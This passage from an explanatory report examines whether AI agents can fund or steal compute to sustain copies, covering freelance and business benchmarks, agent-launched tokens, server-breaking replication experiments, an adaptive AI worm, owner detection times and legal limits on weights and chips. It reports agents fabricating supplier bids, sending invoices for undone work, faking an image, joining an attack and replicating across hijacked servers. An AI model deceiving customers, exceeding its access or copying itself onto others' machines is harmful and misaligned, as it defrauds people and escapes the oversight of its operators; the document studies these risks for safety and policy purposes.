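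The most detailed account of a single agent is no easier to check. Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent* is written in the voice of Fortune Cat, an agent that had been running on Conway Cloud for just under ten days. It had about $7.61 in credit left, and its main source of income was supposed to be tips for technical articles. The post doesn't give its earnings or starting balance, so the $7.61 could be what remained of a $10 deposit or a $500 one. Fortune Cat had also launched 371 worker agents, all of which had stopped. They were short-lived helpers, so their stopping doesn't show whether an agent's offspring can support themselves.

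No independent record of any Automaton's income, costs and survival has been found. Bankless also said that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud could supply compute at a meaningful scale. The design works in theory, and people have run the software, but only its promoters and users claim that it can cover its own costs.

### What freelance work would pay

Tests of paid work give a better idea of what agents could earn. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on projects that human freelancers had already completed. The research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI developed the benchmark together.

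Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 projects from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, including architecture, video, data analysis and web apps. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. One client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The agent gets the original brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent's work passes if a majority think a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

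In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects (6 of 240). A year later, Scale Labs listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% (51 projects) and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% (50 projects).

A higher pass rate doesn't necessarily mean a profit, because income from the successes has to cover the cost of the failures. The table divides the testers' spending limits by the pass rates. The limits come from Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

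| Agent | Pass rate | Spending limit per project | Cost per accepted project at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $30 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | About $950 |

An agent that spent its full allowance would lose money on $200 projects, whichever model it used. The average project is worth $633 because a few large ones raise the average, and at that price only Opus 4.8 would make a small profit. Fable 5 passed almost twice as often as Opus 4.8 but had three times the allowance.

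Actual costs were probably lower, because the testers chose limits that most projects wouldn't reach. If Fable 5 spent half its allowance on average, each accepted project would cost about $475. Fable 5 could then make a profit if the projects it passed were worth as much as the average project. Scale Labs defines a "dollars earned" measure that would help determine whether it could, but its leaderboard ranks agents by pass rate.

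Nobody paid the agents for this work. To earn money as freelancers, they would have to find clients, pay the platform's fees and discuss changes. The benchmark leaves out projects that need direct contact with the client. A freelancer who failed four jobs in five would also soon struggle to get hired.

An agent could protect its reputation by sending only its good work, if it could tell which work was good. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the benchmark and calibrated it on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. Even if the judge passed every acceptable project, about two thirds of the projects it passed would have been unacceptable. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to spot the fake.

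The benchmark may also understate what an agent could earn, because it covers many kinds of work, while a self-funding agent could choose the jobs it does best. In the first round of tests, agents succeeded mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could do a whole job, let alone run a business.

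### Agents that run businesses

Andon Labs, a startup that studies how well AI can run companies, built *Vending-Bench 2* to test whether an agent can run a business for a simulated year. The agent buys stock for a vending machine, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Some deliveries arrive late or not at all, and some customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

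In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance, $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance. Astra's balance averages about $43 a day over the year, while an H100 costs about $72 a day at the cheaper rate in the previous section. The sales are simulated, but the comparison suggests how much a small business would have to earn to keep even one copy running.

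Andon has also tested agents with real customers. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, an article on the French site Developpez, describes a vending machine that the company put in Anthropic's office in early 2025. The first models gave products away, turned down good deals and hallucinated physical objects. By late 2025, frontier models were running the machine at a profit. This is the best evidence that an agent can earn money from a steady business, but the article doesn't say whether the profit accounted for the cost of inference.

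Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, has been less successful. Andon gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop that rents for $7,500 a month, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock and interviewed the staff. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent was $30,000 of that. At that rate, the $100,000 would last about six and a half months, while the lease runs for three years. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reported in mid-September that the shop still wasn't profitable.

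An agent that sold digital services wouldn't have to pay rent on a shop or wages to three people, so those losses are weak evidence about whether it could pay for its compute. Luna's mistakes are more relevant. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon's staff had told it to look up the policy. It also approved time off that left nobody to open the shop. A business that needs people to catch such mistakes still has a human sponsor, even if its sales cover its costs.

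Agents that had to find their own line of business did worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven frontier models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing and had spent about $2,800 on inference and $360 on purchases and other transactions. The inference bill exceeded the agents' combined $2,100, so somebody else must have paid at least part of it. Inference cost an average of $133 per agent per day, even though almost all of the agents were asleep most of the time.

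Three days is too short to judge a new business, and seven agents are too few to rule out occasional successes. If one agent in five could make a profit, a group of seven would still contain no winners about a fifth of the time. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs also think up businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. Eight of these businesses, including a translation service and a shop for funeral programs, together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. If those figures leave out inference costs, the true losses were larger. Most new businesses lose money at first, and the results don't show how many of these would eventually recover their losses.

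### Income from tokens

Some agents have obtained money without selling work. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that manages a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 BBC article whose headline calls it a "crypto millionaire". They also mention Spore.fun, a 2024 project in which agents with their own wallets reproduce and compete.

Qu and colleagues say that most such systems have a single source of income, typically meme coins, which are cryptocurrencies that people buy because they like the joke or hope the price will rise. An agent that issues or promotes one can become rich if enough people buy it. Because people buy for those reasons, the money isn't evidence that the agent can do useful work.

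An agent could pay for compute with money from speculation as well as money from customers. At the Nebius prices in the previous section, $1 million would keep a small model running on one H100 for about 25 years, or a trillion-parameter model on eight H200s for just over two and a half years. But the agent would first have to sell its coins, and selling a large holding can push the price down.

A successful coin is therefore much like a sponsor's lump sum, and there is no reason to expect a second one when the money runs out. Copying the agent wouldn't help much, because a thousand agents with a thousand coins would compete for the same speculators. Qu and colleagues add that a change in a platform's rules could cut off this income. They don't give financial accounts for either project, so it isn't clear whether the income covered the full operating cost, or for how long.

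### Whether one profitable niche is enough

On today's evidence, compute costs are a serious obstacle to the spread of agents that have to support themselves. Agents can do some valuable work, but nobody has shown that an agent can find customers, satisfy them and pay all of its own bills for months.

Qu and colleagues reply that one profitable activity would be enough. They cite a developer who reported that his agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention MiniMax M2.5, a model whose makers say it can run for about a dollar an hour. The blogging agent may have used a different model, but at that price a week of continuous inference would cost $168, leaving $32 for other expenses.

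This example also suggests why a narrow niche might not support many copies. The posts earned about 10 cents each. Suppose a second copy published another 2,000 posts, and the same readers divided their attention between the two copies. Each copy would then earn $100 a week and spend $168. The niche would support one copy but not two, because $r(N)$ in the free-entry condition falls below $c$ as soon as the second copy enters. Qu and colleagues' reply is a good reason to expect some self-funding agents, but large numbers of them would need a large market or many separate niches.

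Agents could search for those niches by trial and error. Wen expects most Automatons to fail and a few to do very well, as startups do. Suppose launching an agent costs $100, and one in a hundred finds a business that makes $50 a day after costs. A sponsor would spend about $10,000 per success and could earn it back in 200 days, even though most of the agents failed. Tests that report only average earnings could miss this, so a better test would run many agents for months and publish each one's accounts.

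The evidence could also go out of date quickly. The best pass rate on the Remote Labor Index rose more than eightfold in a year. If the cost of each attempt had stayed the same, this would have helped agents as much as an eightfold fall in the price of compute. But the testers also raised their spending limits, so the gain was smaller. Cheaper models would help most with work that agents can already do well.

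Earning money dishonestly would make it easier for a copy to break even. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximize revenue may find that illegal activities pay better than legal ones. Automaton's rules forbid fraud and spam and require the agent to stop running rather than harm anyone. But the software is open source, so someone could remove those rules, and a model may not follow them anyway.

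Some agents have already turned to deception under much less pressure. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 made up supplier bids while building up its $11,182. In Bottleneck Labs' test, an agent running Qwen 3.8 sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it hadn't done. The organizers canceled all the invoices immediately, so the test's zero revenue doesn't show how many people would have paid. An agent running on stolen compute might not need their money.

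## Whether copies can run on compute that someone else pays for

When a copy runs on a hijacked server, the server's owner pays for the hardware and electricity. The copy needs no income to keep running, so the break-even condition no longer limits the number of copies. Instead, the limits are how many suitable machines the copies can get into and how long they can stay. The hardware can also belong to the agent's own developer. According to an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, this happened in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

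### Breaking in and setting up a copy

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published the results of more than 1,000 runs in which an agent had to break into a server, install a model there and get it to answer requests. The table covers the first server in their tests and excludes runs in which the model refused the task. The Qwen models are open-weight and come from Alibaba.

| Model running the agent | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the server | Set up a working copy |
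|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

The Qwen agents copied their own weights. The Claude agents couldn't, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% therefore shows that a closed model can fill other people's machines with copies of an open one, but it isn't a rate of self-replication. It also suggests what open-weight models might do once they are as capable as closed ones.

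All three Claude models nearly always got into the server, so the improvement from 6% to 81% came from getting the new copy to run more often. Many of the Qwen agents' runs also failed at that stage.

Refusals lowered the overall success rate. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and it succeeded in only 7% of all runs if refusals count as failures. But the refusals were inconsistent, and anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

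Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. They gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, running on a machine in Canada. The model set up a copy in the United States, which set up another in Finland, which set up a third in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened until the researchers stopped the experiment.

A single chain doesn't show how often such chains succeed. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, although the servers also differed at each step. If every copy got only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would reach three copies, but a copy outside a test could keep trying.

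The tests were easy in several ways. The researchers told the agents to replicate and gave them the address of each target. The servers were deliberately vulnerable, had no defences, and had suitable chips and enough disk space for the weights (about 119 GB for the larger Qwen model). Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough.

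### A worm that spread through a test network

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe one that uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine. They chose a 2025 model that fits on a single 80 GB A100 GPU.

In this design, the worm installs both the model and the agent program on machines with a suitable GPU. On other machines it installs only the program, which sends its requests to an infected GPU machine. Agents without their own model resemble provider-hosted agents, except that a hijacked computer runs the model. If an owner cleans up one GPU machine, the agents that relied on it can switch to another, so no single company can cut them all off.

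Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. It spread to an average of 20.4 machines and took about five days to reach half the network. In some runs it reached a seventh generation, meaning copies seven steps from the start. In 41 of 67 attempts, it also broke into machines through flaws made public after the model's training, using published descriptions of them.

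Guan and colleagues argue that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because their worm runs on stolen compute. Their main experiment didn't test this, because the model ran on a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the network. They had too few GPUs to equip the network's five GPU machines in every run. On average, 20.4 machines held copies of the agent program, but none of them ran the model.

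A separate experiment tested whether the worm could install the model on GPU machines to which it already had full access. The worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, compared with 30 of 32 when it only had to install the program. It can therefore spread and can set up its model on a captured GPU, but it did not do both for a week on captured hardware in any run. Air and colleagues' chain combined breaking in with running the model, but only for three copies.

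The shared pool let each run make about ten requests to the model at once, while a single A100 handled roughly three. A worm starting with one captured GPU would therefore spread more slowly at first, but it could speed up later because each new GPU machine would add capacity. The pool's fixed size may be one reason the worm's growth in the experiment was roughly linear, at about three machines a day, before it slowed.

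Stolen compute is free to the worm but still limited. If a hundred agents share an A100 that can handle three requests at once, most will be waiting at any given time.

In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark multiplies the success rates for finding a weakness, exploiting it and installing the program to get an overall rate of about 37%, which he considers high enough to be concerning but still poor. Including the success rate for installing the model lowers this to about 29%, or three to four attempts for each new running copy. The worm retried after failures, often from a different infected machine.

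The network was also unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one weakness and could connect to every other, and none ran security software. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate secretly, and adds that ordinary measures, such as installing updates and dividing a network, still stop it from spreading. However, Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. A criminal might add one, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would work.

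### What the British tests leave out

Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that models have quickly improved at the skills needed for replication. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 replication-related evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The 11 evaluations are among the 20 in RepliBench. They test skills separately, often with simulated versions of outside services. If an agent needed four skills in a row and had a 60% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. A real agent would also have to avoid detection throughout.

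RepliBench is also more informative about buying compute than about stealing it. Its tasks include opening a cloud account and renting a server, and the models did best at getting money and compute. They did worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access, which a copy on stolen hardware would have to do. Raizada and colleagues leave acquiring compute out of their SOCK tests because it is hard to simulate.

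In the same report, AISI judged that models released up to October 2025 were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions. Air and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.6, released four months later, suggest that installing a model on a weakly protected server has since become much easier.

AISI had also seen no model try to replicate without being told to. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate, or that it would try. This offers some reassurance about agents acting on their own, but little about criminals, who can instruct an agent to replicate, as both research teams did.

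### How many machines are within reach

Setup time would hardly limit the spread. In Air and colleagues' chain, each copy took about 54 minutes. If every copy kept making new ones at that rate and none failed, there would be about 67 million within a day. The copies would run out of vulnerable machines with enough memory long before then.

Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most with at least 80 GB of memory. They base this on $472 billion in revenue and prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives about 12 to 19 million, and some of the revenue came from networking equipment, so the true number may be lower. Many of these GPUs also belong to companies with strong security, so the estimate is roughly an upper limit on how many a worm could reach.

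Counts of poorly protected servers give a better idea of the easy targets. One group runs Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work across many machines. Ray's developers intend it for isolated networks, but many owners leave it open to the internet. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* quotes researchers who found more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers in 2025, up from a few thousand when they first investigated. Outsiders could reach these servers, but most may never have been hijacked.

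Another group of machines runs Ollama, a program for hosting open-weight models. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,000 publicly accessible Ollama machines in 130 countries over 293 days, with about 23,000 of them accounting for most of the activity. Insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* separately counted about 25,000. The higher figure probably includes many machines that were online only briefly, so about 25,000 is the better estimate of how many are available at once.

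Machines with Ollama already run models, so an agent could use one of these machines without installing anything. The agent would then depend on that machine's model, which may be too small for difficult work.

None of these counts measures how many machines have enough accelerator memory. The table assumes that different shares of the 230,000 Ray servers are suitable and that each suitable server holds one small copy. The shares are invented, and the rent is the Nebius price for an H100.

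| Share with an 80 GB GPU | Possible running copies | Rent for the same hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,300 | About $250,000 a day |
| 10% | 23,000 | About $2.5 million a day |
| 50% | 115,000 | About $12 million a day |

Even the copies in the lowest row would be a serious problem if they were committing fraud, since each could serve many sessions. Including gaming cards would raise the number of suitable machines, and the number would also grow as models got smaller.

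Internet scans count exposed servers but miss machines on internal networks, where a worm that gets into a company through one weak server may find better hardware. So the number of easily reachable machines could be anywhere from a few thousand to well over a hundred thousand. Better evidence would have to come from surveys that record how much memory machines have as well as whether they are exposed.

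### How soon owners notice

A copy on stolen hardware has to make another copy before the owner finds it. Let $a$ be the number of new running copies that each copy sets up per day while suitable machines are plentiful, and $T$ the average number of days before an owner removes a copy. The population can grow only if

$$aT > 1$$

This is the same condition that decides whether a disease spreads. If cleaned machines are as easy to infect as before, a standard epidemic model also gives the number at which growth stops:

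$$N = H\left(1 - \frac{1}{aT}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the number of suitable machines. Suppose each copy sets up another every five days on average, so $a$ is 0.2. If owners take ten days to notice, $aT$ is 2 and copies end up on half of the suitable machines. If owners take four days, $aT$ is 0.8 and the copies die out. If owners also fix the weakness, $H$ falls and the number of copies falls further.

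Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, which put the median time for companies to detect an intrusion at ten days. Guan and colleagues' worm reached half of its network in five days, but the worm attacked machines with no security software, and Mandiant's figure covers many kinds of intrusion. A model that keeps a GPU busy may be easier to spot than a program that quietly copies documents.

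Moving more than 100 GB of weights also leaves traces. But large transfers and busy GPUs are normal in a company that runs its own AI models, so a copy may attract the least attention on the machines best suited to running it.

Illegal cryptocurrency mining shows that thieves can use other people's GPUs for a long time. The Hacker News (2025) describes ShadowRay 2.0, a campaign that turned Ray clusters with Nvidia GPUs into a self-spreading mining network. It exploited the same flaw as an earlier wave that researchers observed from September 2023 to March 2024. The campaign lasted for months, but individual owners may have noticed much sooner.

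A thief with a stolen cloud account can use similar hardware without breaking into a server. The account's owner might notice when the bill arrives. Running a trillion-parameter model on eight H200s at Nebius prices would add more than $10,000 to the bill in ten days, which a small company would probably notice sooner than a large one. No reliable count of stolen cloud accounts has been found. Guan and colleagues chose not to let their worm use any cloud accounts it came across, but they warn that a future worm could.

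### Competition for stolen hardware

Copies would also have to compete with criminals who already use hijacked machines. Oligo Security, which investigated ShadowRay, saw several groups fighting over the same processors, often shutting down both the owner's work and rival miners. A miner could shut down an AI copy on one of these machines long before the owner noticed either of them.

A criminal who runs a copy on a machine they control gives up the income from mining on it. If mining would earn $5 a day, the fraudulent copy from the earlier example, which takes $60 a day, and the honest translator, which earns $15, are both worth running, but a copy that earns $3 is not. Copies run by criminals therefore still face a break-even threshold, but it is set by what the stolen machine could earn in another use, which may be far below the rent.

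Criminals could quickly switch from mining to running copies if copies became more profitable, because they already control the machines. It is unclear how many copies they could run, since the figures for ShadowRay count exposed servers rather than hijacked ones. They would also need GPUs with enough memory for the model, while some mining can run on ordinary processors.

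## Whether legal limits can be enforced

Legal limits on AI copies work only if someone can find and stop a copy or the people who own or supply it. Criminals who run copies on hijacked servers are already breaking the law in most countries, and a new ban on copying would not make them easier to catch. Companies and governments have tried to enforce limits on model weights, rented compute and chips, with different results.

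### Recalling weights

In February 2023, Meta announced Llama, a family of language models, and offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March, someone posted the weights as a torrent, a file-sharing method in which everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others. CyberScoop reported that a link on the message board 4chan spread quickly and that several torrents of the model soon appeared.

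Meta pursued the websites it could identify. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to take down copies of the weights, and Hugging Face did. Two weeks later it sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site for sharing software, about a program that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. Meta (2023) named one project in the notice and said that most copies of it also infringed Meta's rights. The next day, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects.

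Both websites cooperated quickly, but the weights stayed available because a torrent has no central host that could take the file down. Meta's first requests also came three days after the leak, and a 100-megabit connection can download the largest Llama model (65 billion parameters, or about 130 GB at 16 bits) in about three hours.

Recalling published weights would mean getting every holder to delete them. If 1,000 people have a copy and each is 99% likely to delete it, the chance that no copy survives is about 0.004%, and a single surviving copy is enough to start the sharing again. Websites can block uploads that match the digital fingerprint of a known file, but changing a few weights gives the file a new fingerprint and hardly affects the model.

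Copyright is a weak tool for stopping the spread of model copies. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* says that a user can contest a takedown, and that GitHub then restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues. The owner therefore needs to identify someone to sue, and it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights at all. Copyright also protects the developer's interests rather than the public's. Four months after its first LLaMA model leaked, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, and copyright can't stop people from sharing a model when its developer wants them to have it.

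The law is more likely to work before the weights leak. In June 2023, two US senators wrote to Meta that its vetting of researchers seemed to have been minimal and that anyone could now use the model "without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). A law could require stricter vetting, but each additional holder could still leak the weights. If each of 1,000 approved researchers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%.

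Llama is only one case, and a government facing a dangerous model could do more than send copyright notices, but there is no record of one trying. The US Commerce Department never enforced its licence requirement for exporting closed models' weights and formally repealed it in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### Checking who rents compute

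For nearly twenty years, American cloud companies worked on the understanding that selling computing power to a foreigner was not an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in another country. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The Senate had not passed it by November, when the Commerce Department issued its own rule.

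Under the rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries. The supplier has to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't explain its checks, the supplier has to resolve the problem before supplying the chips.

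"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of a measure the department uses for chip processing. This is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A customer could stay just below the limit and run about 750 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model, paying $81,000 a day in rent at Nebius prices.

Running many copies is also easier to split up than training a large model, because self-hosted copies can work independently, whereas training takes thousands of chips working closely together. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share computing resources or workloads. An operator could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres and lose very little by keeping them separate.

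The rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters rather than on what the customer runs, so it wouldn't apply to most of the copies that worry supporters of legal limits. For example, it wouldn't cover a fraudster in Ohio or an agent that belongs to no company. The rule does establish that the government can make suppliers ask who is using their hardware, and a later rule could require the same for other customers. The department proposed checks for American cloud companies in 2024 but appears not to have adopted them.

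Nobody knows yet how well the new rule works. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

Identity checks on people who rent computing power range from strict to nonexistent. In January 2026, the Commerce Department published conditions in the Federal Register for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which require buyers to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorized remote users. Conway Cloud, by contrast, rents servers to AI agents without asking for anyone's identity. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) calls for a treaty against the spread of self-copying AI. In an online debate about the essay, one participant said they had rented three servers a week earlier, with eight H100s each, without any identity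 check. Those 24 chips could run 24 copies of a small model.

An agent needs only one provider that doesn't check customers' identities. If 95 out of 100 providers turned away every unidentified customer, the agent could go to the other five. But those five might have few chips and could charge more for them, so identity checks by most providers would still restrict the number of copies.

### Tracking chips

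Chips are harder to copy than weights and harder to hide than a cloud account, so they are an obvious target for legal limits. But smugglers have evaded US restrictions on chip exports to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS, which found buyers using research programmes, shell companies and shipments through Southeast Asian countries.

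Estimates of the amount vary because they count different things. C4ADS traced $13.4 million worth of GPUs moving through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes a senator's office on reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The table converts these figures into chips at $25,000 to $40,000 each, the range Guan and colleagues used for data-centre GPUs.

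| Figure | What it counts | Equivalent number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| $13.4 million | GPUs that C4ADS traced | 335 to 536 |
| $800 million | Lowest total for the eight networks | 20,000 to 32,000 |
| $4.6 billion | Purchases linked to Megaspeed, whether or not anyone smuggled the hardware | 115,000 to 184,000 |

The figure in the first row is probably too low, since the traced goods included older and cheaper hardware. Even the figure in the last row is only about 1% of the $472 billion that Nvidia earned over the four years that Guan and colleagues' estimate covers. Export controls may therefore keep most chips away from a restricted buyer. But the hardware in the second row alone would be enough to run 20,000 copies of a small model.

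Prosecutors have started to bring large cases. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions indictments from November 2025 over shipments to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars. A co-founder of the server maker Supermicro faces charges, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). These charges are unproven, and they don't show what share of smugglers get caught.

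Cases also take a long time. The government has five years to bring an export case. The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes* reports that two senators want to extend this to ten years, saying that smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute. A smuggled chip can still be useful after that long, since Air and colleagues used an A100 that was six years old.

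Another bill would pay informants between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their information. The Senate has passed it, but the House still has to vote on it. An employee whose information led to a $100 million fine could get $10 million or more. Rewards that large might lead employees to reveal schemes that no customs inspection would catch.

### Where a chip is and who is using it

Location checks could help authorities notice smuggling sooner. The Chip Security Act passed a House committee 42 to 0 in March 2026, but ZDNet Korea says this version didn't require companies to add location tracking or a remote off switch. By December, the bill called for the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congressional leaders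 had agreed to add it to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed.

Nvidia already has software, Fleet Intelligence, that can estimate where a chip is from the time it takes to exchange messages with a server whose location is known. A signal in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 km there and back, so the chip must be within 200 km of the server. A slow answer is less informative because it could mean that the chip is far away or that the network is busy.

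Data-centre operators install Nvidia's monitoring software themselves, and at first it was voluntary. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made it compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia hasn't announced penalties for refusing. By Guan and colleagues' figures, 100,000 is less than 1% of the data-centre GPUs Nvidia sold over four years.

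Older chips are the hardest to cover. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the Fleet Intelligence software works with the H100 generation and later ones, but only chips newer than the H100 can prove cryptographically that they are genuine. The older A100 isn't on the list of supported chips. The software also can't switch a chip off, so someone would still have to go to the building where the chip is housed or persuade the operator to act.

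A chip's location doesn't identify its user. A customer in another country, or an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet, can rent a chip in an approved data centre in Malaysia. Location checks help keep chips out of a particular country, but to limit copies of a model, a government would also have to check who the customers are or what the chips are doing.

### Missing owners and foreign hosts

Qu and colleagues argue that the threat of liability depends on an owner whom the authorities can identify and who stays responsible for the agent. But an agent may keep running after the person who launched it has lost interest or control. Someone who releases an agent anonymously, out of ideology or curiosity, may also worry little about legal risk, particularly if the launch costs little. Regulation would then deter only people who obey the law.

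Governments can still enforce the law against companies that deal with the agent. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre that starts using American chips for a restricted customer needs permission for the new use, even if the chips are already installed. The United States can't easily send police there, but it can refuse to license more chips. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department could also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. These threats are stronger against a data centre that wants to expand than against one that already has all the hardware it needs.

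Megaspeed's case suggests how slow enforcement can be. The company provided computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the following month. American agents and Singapore police jointly inspected sites, and Singapore and Malaysia opened inquiries into whether servers had gone on to undeclared destinations. US agencies were still investigating in November 2026.

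The owner of Megaspeed's data-centre space in Malaysia acted more decisively than any of these authorities. In April 2026, it ended the contract and took back 68.4 megawatts of capacity. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, that is enough power for about 55,000 chips, not counting cooling. Private companies can often cut off a customer without proving anything in court, if they know who the customer is and have a reason to act.

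If no human owner can be found, a court could try to deal with the AI itself. *Legal Personhood—Three Prong Bundle Theory* proposes giving an AI a legal right only if it can understand the right, can fulfil the duties that come with it, and would face consequences for breaking them. An AI that can run only on one server might qualify, because police could seize the server. If the same AI gained the ability to copy itself across a network, a court would reconsider and might narrow its rights. The AI could regain them by moving to a single machine and proving that it had never copied itself.

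Proving that no other copies exist would be very hard, since a copy on a hidden disk leaves no trace in the original. The proposal also relies on AI systems wanting legal rights enough to accept the conditions. It could work for an AI that wants to own property openly, but an agent that already gets its compute from a host that doesn't check who its customers are has little reason to come forward.

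### When a line of copies survives

Shutting down one copy achieves little if another has already replaced it. Qu and colleagues express this as a race between copying and removal. A line of copies, meaning an agent and all its descendants, can persist when

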